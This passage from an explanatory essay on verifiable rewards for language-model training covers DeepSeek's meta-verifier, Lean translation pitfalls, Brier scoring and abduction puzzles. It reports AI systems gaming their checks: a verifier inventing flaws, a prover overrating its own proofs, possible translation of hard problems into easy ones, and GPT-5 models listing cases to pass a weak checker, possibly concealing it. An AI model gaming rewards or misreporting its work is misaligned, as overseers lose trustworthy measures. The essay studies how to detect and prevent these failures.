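The formula doesn't depend on the list of flaws. If the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier could also give 0, invent a flaw, and get the full reward. DeepSeek therefore trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the verifier's score. It learned this from experts' grades of the verifier's reports. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that inventing flaws reduced the reward.

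The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise is weaker evidence of better reports than it seems, because training had rewarded the verifier for reports that the meta-verifier rated highly.

DeepSeek then used the verifier to reward the model that writes proofs. It had noticed that this model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them, so it required each answer to contain a proof and an assessment of that proof. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment made up 24%. The table shows the reward in some example cases, assuming that the meta-verifier gives full marks to every accurate assessment.

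| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't solve a problem still gains by admitting that its proof is flawed. This partial credit has a drawback under GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for training. If eight attempts all fail and only one admits it, training would reinforce that attempt's flawed proof along with its honest assessment.

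As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new graded examples. DeepSeek automated the grading. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a flaw. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If none of the reported flaws held up, it received 1. In unclear cases, DeepSeek discarded the proof or asked an expert. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced the human graders. Experts then influenced the grades only through what the models had learned from their earlier grading.

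With a great deal of computing per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. They show that a learned grader can be reliable enough to train a very good prover, at least on competition problems.

The method gives up the kernel's guarantee. For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system kept revising until a proof passed 64 separate checks or the system had used up its 16 rounds. The same model performs every check, so they are not independent. If they were, and each had a one-in-two chance of catching a given error, the error would survive all 64 about once in 18 billion billion cases. But if the model has never learned to notice a certain kind of error, 64 checks are no better than one, and training may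 teach the proof writer to make more errors of that kind. Mathematicians could find such a blind spot at competition level by reading the proofs. This is much harder at research level, where correctness "is hard to establish without expert review", as OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

### When the formal statement means something else

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. The main weakness of rewards from proof assistants is that the kernel can't check whether that statement means what its author intended.

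Suppose someone asks whether n² − 4n + 3 is greater than 0 for every natural number n. It isn't, because at n = 2 it equals 4 − 8 + 3 = −1. A translator might write the claim like this:

```
theorem always_positive (n : Nat) : n^2 - 4*n + 3 > 0
```

Lean will accept a proof of this statement because its natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 4 − 8 is 0. At n = 2 the expression becomes 0 + 3 = 3. For every other n it is also a natural number plus 3, which is always positive, so the proof takes one line. The reward of 1 is correct for the statement as written, but anyone who reads the theorem as ordinary algebra will believe something false. Declaring n an integer fixes this, because subtraction then works as usual and the kernel will reject every attempted proof.

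The same convention can make a true claim false. In ordinary arithmetic, (a − b) + b always equals a, but in Lean's natural numbers, (3 − 5) + 5 is 5. This kind of mistake is easier to discover because a prover can find a counterexample.

A hypothesis that can never hold is more dangerous, because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, a typing error in a problem might give a triangle sides of 3, 4 and 8. No such triangle exists, since the two short sides add up to less than the long one. Lean would therefore accept a proof that the triangle's area is 10 and another that it is 1,000.

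Even experts make such mistakes. Hubert and colleagues found that some statements in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark formalised by hand, had contradictory hypotheses and others were false. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that Harmonic's prover found four exercises that were false as written in a few chapters of Tao's Lean textbook on analysis.

Automatic translation fails far more often. A panel of about three Lean experts judged one translation of each problem by AlphaProof's translator. Before the July 2024 contest, the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 IMO problems, including 81.3% of the algebra problems and 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. On 50 Putnam problems, the rate was 64%. These translations had already passed several automatic filters, including a quick attempt to disprove them. With only 50 problems in each set, the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower.

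The newer evidence is also discouraging. *Euclean* (2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean. The researchers ran Aristotle on 100 of the translations, and it proved 25 and left 19 unresolved. They excluded the remaining 56 because they were false or trivially misstated. The real number of bad translations could be higher, since a statement that Aristotle proved may still differ from the original problem. However, this error rate may not apply to mathematics in general, because geometry is awkward to express in Lean. DeepMind left geometry out of AlphaProof's IMO work because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary concepts.

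Bad translations do little harm to the training of a prover. Hubert and colleagues point out that every formal statement is a valid exercise, whether or not it matches the original problem, because the prover can try to prove or disprove it. This seems right for AlphaProof, which couldn't change the statements it received. But a model that wrote its own statements and earned a reward whenever it proved one could raise its reward by translating hard problems into easy ones, and the kernel would accept every proof.

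To reward translation itself, a program needs something to compare the translation with. DeepMind had correct expert translations for some problems, so it used AlphaProof to try to prove that the model's version was equivalent to the expert's. This makes checking a translation another deduction, but it only works for problems an expert has already translated. For a new problem, a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the original problem. Readers of the 722 manuscripts would also have to check the statement and its definitions, but with a Lean proof they wouldn't have to check the whole argument, which is usually much more work.

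### What the checker never scores

A faithful statement with a valid proof can still be worthless. A checker gives the same reward of 1 for proving 2 + 2 = 4 as for proving a famous conjecture. AlphaProof also subtracts one point per tactic, which favours the trivial theorem because its proof is shorter. The program that assigned AlphaProof's problems ranked them by "interestingness", but it based this on whether the prover had tried a problem and how often it had succeeded. Hubert and colleagues leave mathematical taste as an open question.

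Definitions raise the same difficulty. Mathematicians could count 1 as a prime number, and Lean would check proofs under that definition just as well. They exclude it so that every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, apart from the order. If 1 were prime, 6 could also be written as 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and many theorems would need an exception. Excluding 1 is better because it makes the rest of the subject simpler, which no single proof can show.

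Proof checking doesn't test the choice of axioms. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, while other consistent axioms imply that they don't, and a proof assistant will verify each theorem from its own axioms. It can list the axioms that a proof uses, but the choice has to rest on other grounds, as it did when Einstein chose the postulates of relativity.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes mathematics as finding patterns, forming definitions and conjectures, and then proving the results from axioms. A proof checker rewards only the proving. People or models can do the other steps, but the checker's result doesn't show whether they chose good patterns, definitions or conjectures.

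Proof checking doesn't score understanding. For *Positivity and negativity for $h$-bases for $n$* (2026), a number theory paper, the AI system Aristotle found the first proofs and verified them in Lean. One of the mathematicians then studied its arguments, questioned it about them, and developed new proofs for the published version. Once formalised, the old and new proofs would earn the same reward.

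## Induction: rewards from fit and prediction

To grade an induction, a program needs data beyond the premises and the conclusion. Suppose a model sees 20 white beans from Peirce's bag and proposes the rule that every bean in it is white. A program can draw 30 more beans and give a reward of 1 if they are all white. One black bean would refute the rule, but a false rule can still pass. If 1% of the beans in a large bag are black, the rule passes 74% of the time, since 0.99³⁰ is about 0.74. Drawing 300 beans instead lowers this to about 5%.

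Unlike a proof checker, a test of an inductive rule can accept a false one even when the test works as designed. More data make such errors rarer but do not rule them out.

A checker can reward induction in four main ways. It can measure how well the model's rule fits the data the model has seen, or how well the rule predicts held-out data. It can score the model's forecast after the event. If the rule is a computer program, the checker can run it on unseen tests. The tests must be unseen because, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns, a checker that runs only visible tests can reward code that doesn't do the intended job.

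### Fit and complexity

Fit is the easiest of these to compute because it needs no extra data. The usual measure is the squared error. The program squares the difference between the rule's prediction and the observed value at each data point, then adds up the squares.

A reward for fit favors more flexible rules, because they nearly always fit better. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height. Adding a squared term gives a curve with three, which becomes the line again if the new parameter is 0, so the best curve can't fit worse than the best line. It usually fits slightly better even when the true relationship is a line, because the extra parameter lets the curve bend toward random errors in the data. A polynomial with 100 parameters can pass through any 100 points at different positions. It would earn a perfect reward for fit, but its predictions between the points could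 be very wrong.

Statisticians correct for this by charging for each parameter. Two common formulas are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), from the 1970s, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. For n data points with normally distributed errors, k parameters and a total squared error of S, they are, apart from constants that are the same for every model:

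AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

Lower values are better. Suppose there are 100 data points and two candidate models.

| Model | Parameters | Squared error | n ln(S/n) | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50 | −69.3 | −65.3 | −60.1 |
| B | 8 | 42 | −86.8 | −70.8 | −49.9 |

B's better fit lowers its AIC and BIC by 17.4 relative to A's. Its six extra parameters raise its AIC by 12 (2 each) and its BIC by 27.6 (ln 100, or about 4.6, each). B therefore has the lower, and so better, AIC but the higher BIC. If these were the two answers in a GRPO group and the reward was minus the AIC, B would get an advantage of +1 and A would get −1. Switching to BIC would reverse the signs, so training on the same data would favor A.

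Both formulas are valid. AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source. BIC approximates how probable each model is given the data, and if one of the candidates is true, BIC will almost certainly pick it once there are enough data. If A were true and a special case of B, B's six extra parameters would still cut the squared error by about 3 on average. The actual cut is 8, which is some evidence for B, enough to favour it under AIC but not under BIC. B scores better only if the penalty per parameter is below 2.9. The reward's designer has to choose that penalty, and so makes part of the inductive judgement that the reward was supposed to grade.

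### Held-out data

Held-out data can make the penalty unnecessary. The model could form its rule from 80 of the 100 points, and the program could score the rule on the other 20. Bending the rule to fit random errors in the 80 points doesn't improve its score, because the other 20 have different errors.

The author still has to decide which points to hold out. If the points are daily measurements and the program picks 20 at random, most of them will lie between days the model has seen, and a rule that just joins neighbouring points may do well. If the program holds out the last 20 days instead, the same rule may fail. With only 20 points, the worse of two similar rules could also score higher by chance.

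If the same 20 held-out points supply the reward for thousands of training steps, the model will gradually fit them too. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had this problem when they trained a model to forecast news events. Going through the questions more than once caused severe overfitting, because by the second pass the model had in effect learned the outcomes. They therefore used each question once, in chronological order.

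### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Future events make especially good held-out data, because their outcomes can't be in any training set. But forecasts are usually uncertain, so a model should state a probability, which the program then scores, most commonly with the Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950. If the model states a probability q, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is −(q − y)².

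Suppose the true probability is p. The event then happens with probability p, for a reward of −(1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a reward of −q². On average the model gets:

expected reward = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

= −(q² − 2pq + p)

= −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q. The term before it is 0 when q = p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, the average reward is −0.21 for stating 0.7, −0.25 for stating 0.5, and −0.30 for stating 1. A scoring rule with this property is called "proper".

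Some natural alternatives to the Brier score aren't proper. If the reward were 1 − |q − y| and an event had a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average and a forecast of 1 would earn 0.70, so training would push forecasts to 0 or 1. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is proper, but it has no lower limit, so a model that states 0 for an event that then happens gets a reward of minus infinity. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports steadier training with the Brier score than with the logarithmic one, and suggests this may be because the Brier score is bounded.

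### Training a model to know when it is guessing

Ordinary RLVR gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model knew it or guessed it. Since a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know", the model has every reason to guess and none to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q along with each answer, and added a Brier term to the reward:

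reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 1, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets −1. With a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

Both parts of the formula are necessary. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This reward increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly. With the Brier term alone, the model could get the maximum reward every time by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic one would again reward deliberately wrong answers. With the logarithmic term, an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct would receive a lower expected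 reward than a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63.0% correctly, and its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, was 0.37. Stating 100% confidence every time would give the same error at that accuracy, since 1 − 0.63 is 0.37. With the Brier term, the model answered 62.1% correctly and its calibration error fell to 0.03. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward.

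The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On six datasets outside the training data, ordinary training raised the average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the Brier term lowered it to 0.21, which is still large.

### Training a model to forecast events

The HotpotQA questions have known answers, so the model was estimating the limits of its own knowledge. Turtel and colleagues applied the Brier score to real forecasts. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and added 100,000 program-generated questions. For the Polymarket questions, they gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before a chosen date and asked for a probability. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question was settled. The table gives the Brier score as an error, so lower is better, and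 a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, averaging seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly improved the model, though it remained well behind the betting market. The comparison with o1, a leading reasoning model of the time, is less convincing because averaging several forecasts tends to improve a Brier score by itself, and a version trained with a different algorithm, which scored 0.192, was not significantly better than o1. Three of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs. The company's proprietary method produced the generated questions, so other groups can't easily repeat the larger experiment.

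The study also found a conflict between the Brier score and GRPO. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, the model gave a 0% chance of Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, which was unlikely but possible. When Turtel and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

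The division can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.01 and 0. If it doesn't, they are −0.81 and −1. Without the division, the forecast of 1 gets an advantage of +0.005 nine times out of ten and −0.095 the other time, an average of −0.005, so training favours the honest forecast of 0.9. With the division, any two different rewards become +1 and −1. The forecast of 1 then gets an average advantage of +0.8, because its rare large loss counts no more than each of its frequent small gains. The forecasting model in the Thinking Machines guest post was also trained without the division.

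Even without the division, the reward is noisy because each question has only one outcome. If an unlikely event happens, training reinforces whichever forecast gave it the highest probability, along with the reasoning behind that forecast, however poor. These errors balance out only over many questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise outcomes.

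One way to reduce this noise is to replace the outcome with a market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes small models trained to match Polymarket's prices on 512 heavily traded questions, assuming that the price approximates the event's true probability. The price is available immediately and varies less than a yes-or-no outcome. But the price summarizes traders' opinions, so the reward is no longer based on whether the event happens, and a model that correctly disagreed with the market would lose reward.

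The other difficulty is delay. Researchers can avoid it by using past events, as Turtel and colleagues did, but then they have to keep later information out of the prompts. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on events that hadn't happened yet. Every evening, their system gave the model up to 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The model searched the web and stated a probability for each. The system stored the model's work, looked up the outcomes the following evening, then computed the Brier rewards and updated the model.

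Over eight days, three small open models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration on a common set of 500 questions. But the models could look up betting markets during their searches, so some of the gain may have come from getting better at finding other people's forecasts. The system also discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not retrieve their outcomes the following evening. If postponed or poorly reported events differ from the rest, this skewed the training data.

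A delay of one day is manageable, but Han and colleagues leave longer ones to future work.

### Goodman's "grue"

More data and better scoring rules can't remove the need for an inductive choice, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue". With 2030 as the cut-off, an object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then.

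Every emerald examined so far is green and, by this definition, also grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the data equally well. They also get the same score on held-out emeralds examined before 2030. But for emeralds first examined in 2031, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the language we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if first examined before 2030, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. AIC and BIC also depend on the language we start with, because they count parameters, and the count depends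 on which formulas we choose to write the models in.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer words like "green" because people have long used them in successful predictions. He called this "entrenchment". Entrenchment is a fact about the history of our language, so a program could apply it only if someone had built it in.

Grue-like rules also turn up in ordinary software. Many twentieth-century programs stored only the last two digits of a year and assumed the first two were 19. For dates from 1900 to 1999, that rule gave the same results as the correct one, so no test on those dates could distinguish them.

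A similar point applies to learning in general. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, no learning method is better than another on average if any function could have produced the data. A method can do well only by favouring some functions over others, a preference researchers call its inductive bias.

Held-out tests and a preference for simple rules work well in practice anyway. The world evidently isn't a random choice among all possible functions. Weather services check their forecasts against the next day's weather and have improved them for decades, and the model of Turtel and colleagues got better at questions about a period it had never seen. This argument is circular as a justification of induction, because it assumes that what has worked will go on working. But the designer of a reward doesn't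 need to justify induction. Human scientists rely on the same assumption, so it would be odd to object to it only in automated rewards.

The reply works only if training favours the rule we want over other rules that pass the same check. When many rules pass, a model tends to learn whichever is easiest to find.

### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a check that a model could pass without any induction. They used 1,000 puzzles, each of which gives the cars and direction, east or west, of several trains. The model has to give a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The simplest checker applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the correct directions.

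A model can satisfy this checker by answering "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on. Like the polynomial through 100 points, this list fits the data perfectly but predicts nothing about a new train. To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car and applied the same answer again. A list of names then fails, while a real rule about red cars still works.

OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5 nano, listed cases in 368 of the 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini did so in more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and none at the lowest. The full GPT-5 did so in only 4. Most of these answers were to the harder puzzles. On the hardest quarter, GPT-5 nano found a real rule 3% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5. With the simple checker, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77%, well ahead of GPT-5.

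Some answers looked like general rules but named individual cars inside them. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal what they are doing. The evidence for this is weak, because they couldn't see the GPT-5 models' reasoning, and a model trying to write something in the form of a rule might produce the same answers.

They also attribute case-listing to RLVR, because none of the models trained without it listed cases. But two OLMo models trained with RLVR never listed cases either, though a newer OLMo model with more RLVR training listed them in 13 puzzles. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so their training methods are presumed.

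Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker and one with the renaming check. With the simple checker, the model's reward kept rising after about step 250, but the reward it would have earned under the renaming check levelled off. By the end, the two rewards differed by about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the run that used the renaming check, the difference stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the checker was the only difference between them.

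Renaming is easy, but it blocks only answers that list names. A model could still describe each eastbound train in full, as "three cars, the first short and red, the second long and blue", and join the descriptions with "or". If no westbound train matched any of the descriptions, this answer would still pass after renaming, yet it would predict almost nothing about new trains. A checker that tested the rule on new trains would usually catch it.

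### Good predictions without the law behind them

A model can also do well on new cases without learning the law that produced them. Vafa and colleagues tested this by using Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, then training a small language-model-style network, with 109 million parameters, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

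They then checked whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained the network further on some of the true forces and had it predict others. Its predictions for our solar system were poor. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

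The five formulas show that the network was not applying one law everywhere. They shouldn't be taken too literally, though, because a formula search will return a formula even for predictions that follow no law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, leaves open why the network didn't apply a single law.

The network did what its training rewarded, which was to predict positions accurately. That doesn't require knowing the force law. Johannes Kepler could predict positions from ellipses before Newton explained the ellipses with a force. The law matters when someone wants to use the model for a different task.

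Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move from a record of the game, then trained them to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had kept the information needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest. Networks whose predictions depended more on the true board also adapted better to new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

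These networks learned by predicting the next token, not by reinforcement learning. But a reward for accurate predictions would have the same limitation, since it would fully reward any method that predicted well. A better held-out test would include new kinds of question as well as new solar systems. Whoever writes those questions has to know in advance which other quantities the law should explain.

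### When the score is the goal

In all of these cases, the score is evidence of something else, such as a true rule or an accurate forecast of future events. For some problems, a high score is the whole goal. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any candidate, and language models propose changes to the code. The score guides this search and doesn't retrain the models, but the same function could serve as a reward.

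For example, a mathematician may want the largest possible graph (a network of points and lines) with a certain property. The scoring function runs the candidate program, checks that the graph it produces has the property, and returns the graph's size. The mathematician needs only the graph, so it doesn't matter whether the program would produce good graphs in other circumstances. A program that had memorised a record-breaking graph would be just as useful. Grue-like rivals are harmless here because no one uses the score to draw conclusions about unseen cases.

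AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. The system was also tried on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

The system has also produced a better method for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. This task again requires induction, because Google wants the method to work on future jobs and a score on past jobs is only evidence that it will. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require experiments by hand, because no program can score them.

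Writing the score can be difficult even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes how they spent many months finding constraints they hadn't stated and adjusting the scores until the system produced valid solutions.

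## Abduction when the true explanation is known in advance

Deduction and induction both have workable automatic rewards, and abduction can have them too when the true explanation is known in advance. For example, a program can grade a hypothesis about where Peirce's handful of beans came from if the program put the handful there itself.

Take a small invented world with two rules:

1. If the bulb is dead, the lamp is off.
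2. If the fuse has blown, the lamp is off and the fridge is off.

A program picks one of the two causes, say the dead bulb, and computes its effects. It gives a model the rules and the observation that the lamp is off while the fridge is running, prompts it for the cause, and compares the answer with the recorded cause. "The bulb is dead" earns 1 and "the fuse has blown" earns 0. The reward is automatic and based on a fact about the puzzle. The program can produce millions of similar puzzles with more rules and longer chains of causes.

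But the observations have to identify a single cause. If the program reports only the lamp, both causes explain it, and a model that answers "fuse" gets 0 for a sensible explanation. The author could discard such puzzles, or ask for a probability and score it with the Brier score.

The program could also test the explanation without using its record, by adding the proposed cause to the rules and deriving the consequences. This deductive check accepts either cause, but it also accepts "the bulb is dead and the fuse has blown", so the checker must reject explanations with superfluous parts. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) uses generated fictional worlds to test whether models have this preference for simple hypotheses.

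### Training on generated puzzles

In *Beyond 'Aha!'*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles of this sort. An "aha moment" is when a model in reinforcement learning suddenly starts to correct itself and backtrack. These moments are hard to predict, so the researchers tried to teach the underlying skills deliberately. Like Peirce in 1878, they defined each kind of inference by what is given and what is missing, so abduction infers a hypothesis from a rule and an observation. A program then generated puzzles for each kind.

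| Kind | Puzzle | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Logical formulas containing letters such as A and B | True-or-false values for the letters that make every formula true |
| Induction | A sequence with a gap, such as 1, −1, 2, 0, ? | The term that fits the pattern (here 3) |
| Abduction | If-then rules, some known atoms (basic statements) and several goals | The smallest consistent chain of premises that leads to the goal |

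A correct answer earned +2 and a missing or unreadable one −2. The format added or subtracted 1.

Training had three stages. First, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, one on each kind of puzzle. The 7-billion-parameter copies needed only 400 puzzles each. Next, they merged the three specialists into one model by taking a weighted sum of their parameters. Finally, they trained the merged model on ordinary mathematics problems. (In their 2025 preprint, Hu and colleagues name a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, for the first stage but report the same scores, so it isn't clear which one produced them.)

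The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks, five in mathematics, one in programming and one in science.

| Model | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, already tuned to follow instructions | 35.3 | 44.6 |
| Deduction specialist | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| Induction specialist | 37.0 | 46.9 |
| Abduction specialist | 36.5 | 46.6 |
| Merged | 37.8 | 48.1 |
| Original, then mathematics training | 37.8 | 47.4 |
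| Merged, then mathematics training | 39.0 | 48.8 |

Every specialist improved on subjects it had not trained on, but the gains were small. Starting the mathematics training from the merged model instead of the original added 1.2 points at 7B and 1.4 at 32B. Hu and colleagues also report gains of about 11 points in mathematics for an "oracle ensemble", which counts a question as solved if any of the three specialists solves it. Nobody could use the ensemble as a model, because choosing the right specialist requires knowing the answer. Some gain is also to be expected, because three varied attempts will usually beat one.

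Abduction contributed little to the merged model. The best weights were 1.0 for the deduction specialist, 0.2 for induction and 0.1 for abduction. With these weights, the merged 7B model averaged 41.1 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.9 with equal weights and 39.2 for the original model. Hu and colleagues compared the weights on benchmarks that also appear in their main results, so the merged model's lead is probably somewhat inflated.

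The Qwen2.5 base model, which had no instruction tuning, gained much more. Training on the abduction puzzles alone raised its average from 21.9 to 32.0. This gain may not depend on rewarding correct answers, because *Spurious Rewards* reports large gains in a related Qwen model when coin tosses decided the rewards. Hu and colleagues report no run with random rewards.

### Whether the puzzles match their labels

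In the deduction puzzles, the solver receives the rules and the desired result, that every formula is true, and must find values that would produce it. This is abduction by the paper's definition, but Hu and colleagues class it as deduction because the solver has to try values, derive their consequences and correct any contradictions.

The abduction puzzles have a more serious problem. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, examined the released data and found that the answer key recorded only whether each goal could be reached. A model could therefore answer by looking for the goal among the rules. In all three examples that Hu and colleagues print, two of the three goals are never the conclusion of any rule, so a model can mark them unreachable without explaining anything. Even a reward that matches the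 answer key perfectly might therefore not reward abduction.

Cao and colleagues corrected the puzzles with a program that searched for the truth values that would make each reachable goal true. They then tested whether learning one kind of inference helps with the others, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Two large "teacher" models wrote solutions to the puzzles, and two "student" models with 8 billion parameters learned to reproduce them. Combining each teacher and student with each of four training methods gave 16 set-ups for each kind of inference.

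Training on deduction improved induction in nine of the 16 set-ups and abduction in nine. Training on abduction improved deduction in only four and induction in five. Deduction training also worked better than abduction training on True Detective, a set of multiple-choice detective puzzles that seem to require abduction. Qwen3-8B's best score there was 44.5% after deduction training and 38.6% after abduction training. Across five more realistic test sets, however, its best averages were 70.1 after deduction training, 69.5 after induction training and 69.3 after abduction training, which are too close to rank the three.

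The poor transfer from abduction may be partly due to the teacher models. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, solved 16% of the abduction puzzles and 33% of the deduction puzzles, and Cao and colleagues didn't remove its wrong solutions. The other solved 74% of the abduction puzzles, but about 45% of its abduction responses were too short to use. Abduction may also be harder for these models. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large language models generally do worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones. Cao and colleagues used only one task for each kind of inference, so their ranking may reflect those three tasks more than deduction, induction and abduction in general.

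### Scoring explanations without an answer key

In these experiments the author decides what counts as the right explanation. He and colleagues object to this, because several explanations may fit the same observations equally well. Their framework, GEAR, asks a model for a set of hypotheses, each written as a short program, and scores them without an answer key. It uses three measures:

- Consistency: does the hypothesis reproduce every observation?
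- Generalisability: for what share of a fixed sample of inputs does it make a definite prediction?
- Diversity: how much do the predictions of the different hypotheses vary?

Suppose a hidden rule turns 1 into 1, 10 into 1 and 100 into 1. The table shows what three hypotheses that fit these examples predict for new inputs.

| Hypothesis | 12 | 20 | 1000 | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the three observed pairs | none | none | none | 0 |
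| Reverse the digits | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GEAR measures diversity in two ways. The first is the average number of different predictions per input. The last two hypotheses make two for 12, two for 20 and one for 1000, an average of 1.67. The second is dissimilarity, which is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 here because the hypotheses share one of their five distinct predictions.

If the answer key is "reverse the digits", a model that answers "always 1" gets no credit, even though its answer fits every observation it was given. He et al. collected 17,835 hypotheses that fitted the one to four observations given, and estimate that benchmarks with a single gold answer would mark about 80% of such hypotheses wrong. They call these hypotheses equally plausible, but that is too generous because a very odd rule can also fit four observations.

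The objection seems right about any one puzzle, but an answer key still carries information over thousands of them, because the model gets more reward by guessing the kinds of rule that puzzle authors tend to use. If those authors often reverse digits, though, the model will learn to suspect reversed digits, whether or not that habit helps it elsewhere.

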